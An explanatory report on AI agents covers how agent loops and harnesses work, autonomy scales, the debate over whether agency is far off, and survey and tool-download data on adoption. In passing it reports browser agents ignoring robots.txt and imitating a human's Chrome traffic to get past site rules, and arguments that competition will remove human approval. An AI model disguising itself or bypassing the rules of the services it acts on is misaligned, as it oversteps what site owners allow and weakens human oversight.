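# AI agents in use by companies, criminals and states, and what they can do

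## What is an AI agent, and how does it differ from a chatbot?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions. It acts through tools, which are software that lets it run programs, send emails, change files or query databases. A plain chatbot produces only text, and the reader decides what to do with it. If a user asks why a program crashes, a chatbot will suggest a repair, while an agent can open the program's files, make the repair and run the program again to check that it works. Most current agents and chatbots are built on a language model, a trained network that reads text and produces the text that comes next. The uses of agents already range "from email triage to cyber espionage", according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

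Researchers have never settled on a definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that computer scientists have used the word in different ways since the 1970s, and that the leading companies still do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, emphasizes independence from the user, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition emphasizes the language model, which has to direct its own process and use of tools. The programmer Simon Willison says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An older textbook definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is much broader. It covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, including many machines that people don't usually consider intelligent. Willison's definition is the closest to how present systems work, so the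 loop is a good starting point for explaining them.

### From language model to agent

A language model on its own can only return text. Engineers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software called a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a long text for the model, which contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools with descriptions, a few facts about the computer (such as the folder the user is working in) and the user's request.

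The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and supplies the details, such as the exact command to run. The harness, not the model, runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text, and sends the whole text back to the model, which again returns an answer or a tool call. The cycle ends when the model's output contains no tool call, and the user gets the answer.

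Anthropic's developer documentation illustrates the loop with a request to fix the failing tests for a file of login code. Software tests are small programs that check whether other code gives the right results. In that example everything goes well, and the agent needs only three rounds of tool calls and a closing message. A slightly longer version, in which the first repair is not enough, shows more of what the loop makes possible. Each turn is one pass through the loop.

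1. The model drafts a plan (run the tests, find the cause, repair it, run the tests again) and requests a run of the tests. The harness runs them and returns the report: three tests fail, all of them about login sessions that should have expired.
2. The model requests the contents of two files, the login code and the tests. The harness returns both.
3. The login code compares a time in seconds with a time in milliseconds. The model requests an edit that converts one into the other, and then another run of the tests. Two of the three now pass. The third still fails, with a message that one session has no expiry time at all.
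4. The first diagnosis was incomplete, so the model revises its plan and requests a search of the whole project for code that creates a session. The search turns up another file, which leaves the expiry time blank.
5. The model requests an edit to that file and a run of the full set of tests, in case the change has broken something elsewhere. Everything passes.
6. The model returns a short account of the two repairs, with no tool call. The harness treats this as the end of the task.

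The agent searched the project in turn 4 without being told to, in response to the error message in turn 3. A different message would probably have led to a different step. An ordinary automation script would have done this search only if its programmer had foreseen the problem. A chatbot with the same model would have offered the repair from turn 3, and the user would have had to find out that it was only half right. The agent relies on tests to check its repair, so it will most likely miss any fault that the tests miss.

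The loop ends only when the model stops producing tool calls, so an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. Developers can limit this by capping the number of turns or the money spent. A cap of two turns would have stopped the agent in Anthropic's example before it changed anything. The harness can also hold a tool call until a person approves or refuses it, which is known as having a human in the loop. If the person refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of its call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

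### Memory, sub-agents and shared tools

The model retains nothing from one call to the next. An agent seems to remember what it did five minutes ago because the harness resends the entire history with each call, so the text grows with every step. But every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can handle at once. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, which can fill the window. The harness then compacts the history by replacing the older part with a summary, and details can be lost. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, warns that instructions from early in a session may not survive.

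Agents use files to store information they need to keep long term. Claude Code loads one file of standing instructions that the user writes and another of notes that the agent has saved, for example on the user's preferences. Each new session starts by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes, whichever comes first. A person can open and read these files.

A sub-agent is a second agent that the first one starts to do part of the job. It usually begins with an empty context window and returns only its final response. If a sub-agent reads forty files to answer one question, the main agent receives only the answer, which saves space in its own context window. Sub-agents can also make checks more reliable. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends using one for the final check on a piece of code, because a fresh context does not contain the assumptions that went into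 writing the code.

Tools come from many makers, and without a standard a developer has to write a new connection for every pairing of agent and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is one such standard. IBM's *What is Model Context Protocol (MCP)?* compares it to a USB-C port. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, which offers a list of tools. When the model picks one, the harness sends the server a message with the tool's name and input. In one example from the standard's maintainers, the tool is "search" and the input is "otters".

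Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Its maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog that developers were then downloading its software kits 97 million times a month, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it. By July 2026, monthly downloads were close to half a billion, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly, but this much growth suggests that connecting a model to tools has become routine. MCP covers little beyond the connection itself. In Codex, for example, the built-in restrictions on what a command can access don't apply to MCP tools, which have to enforce their own.

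### Four criteria and five roles

With the machinery in view, it is easier to ask how much of an agent a given system is. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a working answer in order to choose which products to catalogue. They drew four criteria from earlier research and required all four:

- Autonomy: the system makes consequential decisions without continuous input from a person.
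- Goal complexity: it can take a high-level objective and break it into smaller ones. In practice it has to manage at least three tool calls in a row reliably, without step-by-step instructions.
- Environmental interaction: it changes things directly. It must be able to write to a computer, not only read from it, and to choose among tools.
- Generality: it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

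Three tool calls is a low threshold, and the agent in the example above meets it by its second turn. In the paper, "autonomy" means automation without a human in the loop, and words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation, which leaves open whether any such system has goals of its own.

For the autonomy criterion, Staufer and colleagues use the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by the role that remains for the user. Its running example keeps the model, tools, computer and request the same and changes only how the work is divided between the user and the agent. In the example, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

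- Operator: the user does the research and decides every step, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand.
- Collaborator: user and agent agree on a plan and split the work. The user can take over any part at any moment.
- Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user which literature to explore further. The user can comment or pause the work but cannot take it over.
- Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it needs something like a password, or a yes to a consequential action.
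- Observer: the agent delivers a finished report. The user can read a log of its activity and has an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The Index requires at least the collaborator level. Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, uses the same five roles and traces them back to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment.

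Feng and colleagues use the example to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only do arithmetic has a great deal if it runs in the background all day unmonitored. This seems right, though developers don't determine autonomy alone. Anthropic's study treats it as a property of a particular deployment, shaped by the model, the product and the user's habits. Feng and colleagues also worry that some users will approve everything without reading it, which makes them closer to observers than approvers.

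### A thermostat, a chatbot, a coding agent and a homing drone

Both schemes are clear enough to apply to thermostats and weapons, though neither was designed for them. "Homing drone" here means a drone that uses image recognition to steer itself into a target after a person launches it.

| System | Person's role | Goal complexity | Effect on surroundings | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Close to observer | One temperature to hold | Switches the heating | None |
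| Chatbot without tools | Operator | Can write a plan but carries out none of it | Only through its reader | Very wide |
| Coding agent | Anywhere from operator to observer, depending on settings | Dozens of steps towards a broad request | Changes files and runs programs | Wide |
| Homing drone | Observer, or less, once under way | One target to reach | Physical and irreversible | None |

A thermostat meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent because it has a sensor and an effector. It can also run all winter without anyone's approval. It is what Lassiter and Bent call a reactive system, which follows fixed rules linking each condition to an action and has no internal model of the world. It can handle only situations its designers anticipated, and it doesn't meet the Index's criteria for goal complexity and generality.

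A chatbot, by contrast, can discuss nearly anything, but it waits for a person after every reply and changes nothing itself. Staufer and colleagues conclude that a chatbot often does harm when a person acts on what it wrote, for example by running malicious code it produced, whereas an agent can do the harm directly. It has become hard to tell the two apart from the outside, because many products that look like chatbots now include tools and become agents whenever they use them.

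Only the coding agent meets all four criteria, and its place on the scale depends on its settings. In Claude Code, the user can require approval for every file edit and command, or let a second program screen the actions and block the risky ones. Switching from the first setting to the second moves the same model, with the same tools, several levels up the scale.

The drone needs only image recognition and a steering program, not a language model. It has very high autonomy and almost no generality. When a person picks the target, the software only steers the drone. A drone whose software also selects the target is an autonomous weapon, meaning that once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. In both cases, the drone's profile in the table is much closer to the thermostat's than to the coding agent's. The criteria do not measure how much damage an action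 can do, so a low score for agency does not mean a machine is harmless.

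## Why have people thought that AI agency was far off?

A coding agent already meets all four of the Index's criteria, so anyone who says AI agency is far off must mean something more specific. People have given four reasons: nobody needs to build agents, agents will not work reliably for years, people will keep approving every step, and AI systems have no goals of their own. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the rest. Most of the writers below were arguing about which kind of AI is likely, useful or safe, so their arguments bear on timing only indirectly.

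### Nobody needs to build agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for building AI that isn't an agent. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) assessed a small institute that studied the dangers of AI, and criticized its staff for assuming that any very capable AI would be an agent. Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can then follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

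Karnofsky described tools and agents as two short programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent executes the action. Programmers can build the tool wherever they can separate calculating from executing, which Karnofsky thought was possible with practically all existing software. He concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He also thought such a tool would be much safer than an agent.

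Current agents support the point about separation, since the harness executes what the model proposes. But this also means that a programmer can turn a tool into an agent with a modest amount of ordinary software. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's original post described doing this all the time. The commenter would write a program to answer a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible, which the commenter called "a natural progression just in process automation". Karnofsky had allowed that programmers might do something similar on a small scale, by letting a tool collect data without human review once that process had proved reliable.

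The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote the fullest reply. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will win both on cost and on intelligence. The argument about cost uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes that have a slow step. Suppose a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and better software makes everything else *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

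1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*),

which can never exceed 1/*h*. If a human overseer causes half the delay in a stock-trading system, no improvement in the software can make the system more than twice as fast. A rival that removes the overseer has no such limit. Gwern adds that people mostly don't want advice for its own sake. A driver wants to be at the destination, and directions are a substitute for that.

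The same formula shows that the pressure to remove human approval is weak when the software is slow. If a person spends one hour approving a plan that the software needs a hundred hours to carry out, removing the person saves about 1% of the time. Few companies would give up control for so little. But the saving grows as the software improves. Once the software can carry out the same plan in one hour, removing the person halves the total time.

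Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system that can act will also learn better, because it can choose what to look at, how long to compute and which experiment to try next. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, first learned to predict the moves in human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself. This half of the case has a more mixed record, because language models got much of their breadth by predicting a fixed body of text, without taking any actions.

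Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, had a different reason for doubting that powerful AI would take the form of an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI would arrive as a growing collection of services, each built for a task, including the task of developing new services. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers needs vision, planning and speech, which engineers build separately and then combine. A single general agent would need all the same parts, so building them as one system brings little benefit and makes the system harder to control. Drexler counted agents as one class of product among many, but denied that competition would give people much reason to hand over strategic decisions. This is plausible by Amdahl's law, since strategic decisions are rare and take up little of the total time, so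 making them faster would save little.

Both men have since partly revised their views. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he no longer believed the distinction between tools and agents explained why so few experts worried about AI. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a longer account from the same year, also gives a technical reason. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, might make an effective agent "much easier and faster to build" than an effective tool. Karnofsky still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

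Drexler revisited the 2019 report four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. Language models had shown that one system can translate, write code and answer medical questions, which significantly weakened the argument that a general agent would be too complicated to be worth building. Drexler now thought that general agents might be easier to develop than expected, and that their development "seems likely". He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent is worth more than an organised set of narrower ones. The more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* cites the spread of multi-component systems and task-specific "agentic" workflows as signs that AI is developing in this direction. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of interacting services. The same issue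 has the headline "My agents are working. Are yours?", so the services model and the arrival of agents are evidently compatible.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and his co-authors argue that developers should not build general agents. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. The paper treats the push towards agents as real and dangerous, so it doesn't support the view that they are far off. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such restraint probably won't last. AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because customers want it, and the companies can't reliably get docile tools just by wishing for them.

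If nobody needs agents, most people who can use the same model as either an adviser or an agent should choose the adviser. The claim would be weaker if many of them paid for the agent instead, especially if it cost more or made more mistakes. Bengio's proposal needs a different test, because people may build agents without needing to. The proposal would be seriously weakened if non-agentic systems proved much worse at research, or if their users routinely ran them in a loop with tools.

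### Agents will not work reliably for years

By early 2023, some researchers already thought the argument over whether anyone would build agents was out of date. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote that developers were building increasingly agentic systems and had strong economic and military incentives to continue. They wanted people to anticipate the harms while there was still time, and warned that calling a system agentic must not absolve the humans responsible for it.

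Auto-GPT, a free program released at the end of March 2023, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop, with tools, stored notes and instructions to set its own subtasks. It attracted enormous attention but then disappointed many users, who found that it repeated steps, lost track of the goal and ran up bills without finishing. Auto-GPT had most of the components of a current agent, so its failures suggested that the model was the weak part.

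There is also a mathematical argument for expecting such failures, usually associated with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He applied it to the text a language model produces, one piece at a time. If each piece has some chance of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. Others have applied the same reasoning to the steps of an agent. With an error rate of *e* per step, the chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is (1 − *e*)^*n*. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step therefore has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

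This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any single error makes the task fail. The main reply is that an agent can notice and repair its mistakes, as the coding agent in the earlier example did when a test still failed. If the agent repairs a share *c* of its errors, its chance of success becomes (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*. If it repairs nine in ten, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

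| Steps | No errors repaired | Nine in ten repaired | 99 in 100 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |

*Chance of success with a 1% error rate per step.*

An agent that corrects its own errors can complete longer tasks, but it will still fail at a long enough one. Each tenfold cut in the rate of uncorrected errors allows a task ten times as long at the same chance of success. So the disagreement is about how often agents catch their own errors, which surely depends on the work. Software has tests, but a market analysis or a legal letter usually doesn't, and an agent that has misunderstood the request may well repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its work. Some errors, such as a payment to the wrong account, can't be repaired at all.

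Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the most prominent recent case that working agents were far off. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. In its headline about the interview, Fortune wrote that agents would take a decade "before they even work". *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) quotes Karpathy's complaint that they lack intelligence. He also told Patel that a user can't tell an agent something once and expect it to remember. Agents can keep notes in files, but this only partly solves the problem.

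Willison (2025) noticed, though, that by "agent" Karpathy meant something "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". Willison, who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before, defined an agent as a program that runs tools in a loop. A program can easily do that and still be a poor employee, so the two men could agree about what every product could do and still disagree about whether agents had arrived.

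Karpathy drew on his five years working on self-driving at the carmaker Tesla. He described progress in reliability as a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time has achieved only the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work again. Tesla got through perhaps two or three nines while he was there. But if each extra nine in the reliability of a single step takes the same effort and allows a task ten times as long, as in the table above, then steady effort produces exponential growth in the length of task an agent can manage. The speed of that growth depends on how long each nine takes. Each took years at Tesla, where mistakes could kill people, but may take much less time in software, where an agent can try again.

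Average scores can also hide unreliability. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks might always fail the same 20%, or it might fail any task 20% of the time. A user can plan around only the first pattern. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a proposal by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

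If agents consistently completed long tasks, over repeated runs and in work without automatic tests, that would be evidence against the claim that reliable agents are years away. A later section covers measured task lengths, which are part of that evidence. Karpathy's stricter version of the claim would be wrong if companies could leave agents in an intern's job for months and the agents learned from corrections as an intern does.

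### People will keep approving every step

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also give a reason to expect delay that doesn't depend on agents failing. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies through many separate decisions by people and organisations. They reject the picture of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species. They use "normal technology" to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

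Their argument about speed separates inventing a method, building products on it, and the slower process of adoption. In Narayanan's slides on the essay, language models are an invention and an AI code editor is a product. Individuals who use AI to make simple apps are early adopters, and the full effects come only after people have adapted to the technology. He sees a "big gap between models and products", and holds that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. The history of electric motors supports their argument. Owners had to rebuild and reorganise their factories to get the full benefit of the motors, which took decades.

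According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to remain in charge of AI, and controlling it to become a growing part of human work. This is broader than predicting that someone will approve each action. Drexler distinguishes between participating in a process, guiding it and monitoring it. A manager who sets an agent's budget, limits its access and audits its work has real control over it without approving any single step. If control means this, an agent can be very autonomous and still be under human control. Only the narrower prediction, that people will keep approving each step, implies that autonomous agents are far off.

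Gwern replies to that narrower prediction in his essay. People who supervise a good automatic system lose the skill to correct it, like drivers who follow their satellite navigation without thinking, and may introduce more errors than they remove. In chess contests between teams of humans and computers, the human partner helped greatly at first, but by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Trading firms stopped having people approve each step long ago because it was too slow, and Gwern thinks it unsurprising that Knight Capital's trading software caused the firm heavy losses before anyone could intervene.

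None of this refutes the argument that adoption will be slow across whole economies. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop agents in some fields. But adoption can be slow on average and still be very fast among a few users. A hospital has to satisfy its regulators and insurers before an agent can change a patient's record, while a criminal group needs nobody's approval. So although it may take decades to learn how soon agents will transform the economy, we can find out now whether they can already do damage.

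Narayanan and Kapoor still held their view in September 2025, when they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that readers who had come to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was a disappointment had possibly misunderstood their view, since a single product should not change anyone's mind about the course of AI. By the same reasoning, one impressive agent should not change it either. It would be stronger evidence against them if organisations reorganised consequential work around agents within a few years and dropped human approval as they did so. Approvals given too fast for anyone to have read the request would also count against the narrower prediction. A later section presents field data on supervision that bear on both.

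### No such system has goals of its own

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that people expect AI to have desires because every intelligence they have known came from biological evolution. MIRI's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) argues that a system that keeps steering towards a distant result already "wants" it in the behavioural sense. An agent that kept pursuing the same unrequested end across unrelated tasks would be evidence against Drexler's view, but whether it would be enough to refute that view depends on the theories of agency discussed in a later section.

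## What do companies and private users have agents doing?

Companies and private users already pay for agents, which is evidence against the claim that nobody needs to build them. How strong that evidence is depends on what the agents do and how many customers are still only trying them out.

### Five kinds of work

Software engineering is by far the largest use. Coding agents leave traces that outsiders can count, such as a line that names the agent as co-author of a change. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) looked for such traces in 19,388 public MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. The share of new servers with a trace in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and most of the traces came from Claude Code. So programmers now use agents to help build most new public MCP servers. A single trace was enough for a server to count,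 so these figures don't show how much of the code agents wrote. They also miss anyone who used an agent and left no trace.

Some companies now have agents build software they would otherwise have bought. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents gave this as a reason for not buying at least one software product or feature (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Engineers have also had agents rewrite very large programs, which a later section covers.

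Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is one of the best-known cases in customer service. In early 2024 it introduced an assistant, built on OpenAI's models, that deals with refunds, returns and disputed invoices. Klarna said the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. The company started recruiting staff again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

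Agents that browse and shop for users operate on other companies' websites. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can click, type and fill in forms for the user. Staufer and colleagues found that once Comet has a request, it keeps going until it finishes, and the user can't easily steer it along the way. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent does similar work on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, but asks for approval before completing a purchase. Stein cites research that found people mostly use such agents for productivity and learning, so shopping is probably still a minor use.

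Websites and agents have no settled rules for dealing with each other. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. Browser agents often ignore it, and their makers argue that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as the person. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and sued Perplexity in 2025. It can be hard for a site to tell an agent from a person. According to Staufer and colleagues, at least six of the 30 products they studied imitate the traffic of a person using Chrome, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests in a way that websites can verify.

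HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, offers a typical product for office workflows. Companies create "Breeze" agents by filling in a template, with no programming, and can have them start automatically after an event such as a change to a customer's record. On the five-role scale, the user is anything from an operator to a consultant while designing the agent, but may be only an observer once it runs automatically. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, though a company can switch this off for background work. Breeze agents mostly work inside the company's own databases, which limits the damage they can do elsewhere.

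Driverless cars would be too narrow to pass the Index's test of generality, but they act for long periods without a person's input, and their mistakes can kill. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

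On November 11, 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets. The ban does not contradict the crash figures, which average over mostly ordinary driving and are weak evidence of how the cars handle rare situations. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in such situations, as several did here.

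### Thirty products and what their makers disclose

The AI Agent Index gives a broader view of what customers can buy. Staufer and colleagues used language models to find 95 candidates, then screened them by hand. A product had to meet all four criteria for agency described earlier. It also had to be open to the public, be usable without programming skills and handle general tasks. It needed some sign of importance as well, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Thirty products qualified by the cut-off date, December 31, 2025.

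Of the 30 products in the Index, 12 are chat applications with tools, including Claude Code, which counts because it can do general tasks by writing code. Five are browser agents, such as Comet. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, where companies build agents for routine business tasks. Developers most often advertise their products for research and summarising (12 products) or for automating work in departments like sales and support (11). They advertise seven for operating websites, for example to fill in forms or make bookings. The Index leaves out agents that only write code and agents that companies build for internal use, so it can't show how much work agents do in total.

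Nearly all 30 products depend on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers run their own models. A price rise, an outage or a faulty update at one company could therefore affect many seemingly unrelated products. Having so few models does make testing easier. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, so testing the model alone will miss problems they cause.

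The researchers looked for 45 fields of information on each of the 30 products, including eight on safety, evaluation and social impact. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields in that category (56%). The missing share was 66% for enterprise platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields. Only four products had a published safety document about the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, while nine had published capability scores.

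An empty field doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. The researchers used public documents and ran no tests. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. Still, a customer who wants to know how safe an agent is will often find no public information. This lack of information seems most serious for browser agents, which give users the fewest chances to intervene and read web pages that anyone could have written.

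### What 177,000 tools let agents do

Product descriptions show what developers advertise, which may differ from what people use. Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied agents' tools to get a better idea of actual use. An agent can't send email without a tool for it, so the tools people install limit what their agents can do.

Stein searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, for servers that developers had created between November 2024 and February 2026. The search produced 73,338 candidates. After the removal of duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools, 19,388 servers remained, with 177,436 tools between them. A language model then sorted the tools into three kinds:

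- Perception tools read data, for example by searching the web.
- Reasoning tools analyse data or help with planning.
- Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

To check the sorting, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

Perception tools make up 51% of published tools and action tools make up 36%. But people download action tools disproportionately often, and increasingly so.

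| Share of monthly downloads | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools | 27% | 65% |
| Action tools, on servers from registered companies only | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools | 41% | 50% |

*Figures from Stein. General-purpose tools give access to an open environment such as the web; nearly all of their downloads involve action.*

Most of the shift came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These are harder to oversee than specialised tools. If an agent has a tool for transferring cryptocurrency, its owner knows roughly what could go wrong. But a browser tool can fetch a needed document or malware, and the owner would have to check each use to tell which.

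A download shows that someone installed a server, but not that an agent used its tools, and Stein had download counts for only about a fifth of the servers. The calculation also treats each download as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with many action tools raises the share of action even if its users only read data. The early figures are also based on few downloads, about 80,000 in January 2025 compared with 14 million a month about a year later. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the direction of the trend is probably right, especially since it is even stronger among servers from established companies.

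In the same data, agent use is still concentrated in software and IT, which make up 67% of published tools and about 90% of server downloads. Stein also estimated the stakes of the tools from a US survey in which workers say how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools belong to occupations with medium stakes, such as systems administration. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Finance is the main exception. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and many of the newer ones handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment is hard to reverse. Companies may well have more consequential tools that they don't publish.

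### How many companies use agents?

Most official surveys ask about AI in general, and their results vary widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers surveyed in the New York region in August used it. A European Central Bank study, described in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), found that about 70% of euro-area firms made some use of AI in 2025, but only 7% of firms called their use significant.

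Part of the difference comes from the questions surveys ask. The Census Bureau used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services", but in November 2025 it widened the question to any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The difference also depends on which firms are counted. Official British figures put AI use at 35%, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption*, but they cover only businesses with ten or more employees, and small businesses tend to use AI less.

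These surveys also provide very little information about agents. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a special set of Census questions to find out what American workers do with generative AI. By far the most common answer was writing or editing (85%), which requires only a chatbot. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 28% of the businesses using AI selected "virtual agents or chat bots". "Virtual agent" is an older name for an automated customer service chat, so this figure doesn't measure the adoption of agents in the present sense.

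The British government did count agents separately in DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses with at least five employees. The survey found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. But the interviews took place between February and May 2025, before most of the growth in Stein's data. The survey would also have missed staff who used agents without telling the person in charge of technology.

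More recent figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, surveyed 1,719 people online in mid-2026. They were not a random sample of businesses, but Tinkoff and colleagues did define agents for the survey, as systems that can autonomously plan and execute multiple steps in a workflow. They also distinguished experimenting and piloting from "scaling". The previous year's report, as quoted by Revenue Hub, defined scaling as expanding the use of agents within at least one business function. By that definition, an insurer could count as scaling if its IT department was rolling out agents and no other department had any.

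Georgian, an investment firm that backs software companies, used a looser measure. It surveyed executives at large and growing companies that sell software to other businesses, and asked whether they had "adopted" agentic AI. *Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports the results.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, early 2025 | UK businesses with five or more employees | Any use of agentic AI | About 1% |
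| Tinkoff and colleagues, mid-2026 | Organisations with revenue under $1 billion | Experimenting or piloting | 37% |
| | | Scaling in at least one function | 22% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, mid-2026 | Organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Experimenting or piloting | 33% |
| | | Scaling in at least one function | 40% |
| Hemmadi, published May 2026 | Business-software companies in Canada | "Adopted" agentic AI | 44% |
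| | Business-software companies in the US, UK and Israel | "Adopted" agentic AI | 67% |

A year earlier, 27% of large organisations were scaling agents, while the share of smaller ones doing so has hardly changed. No survey here measures full use across a company, which is probably rare. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* points out that only 12% of McKinsey's respondents reported scaling agents in IT, the function where it is most common. The share was 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

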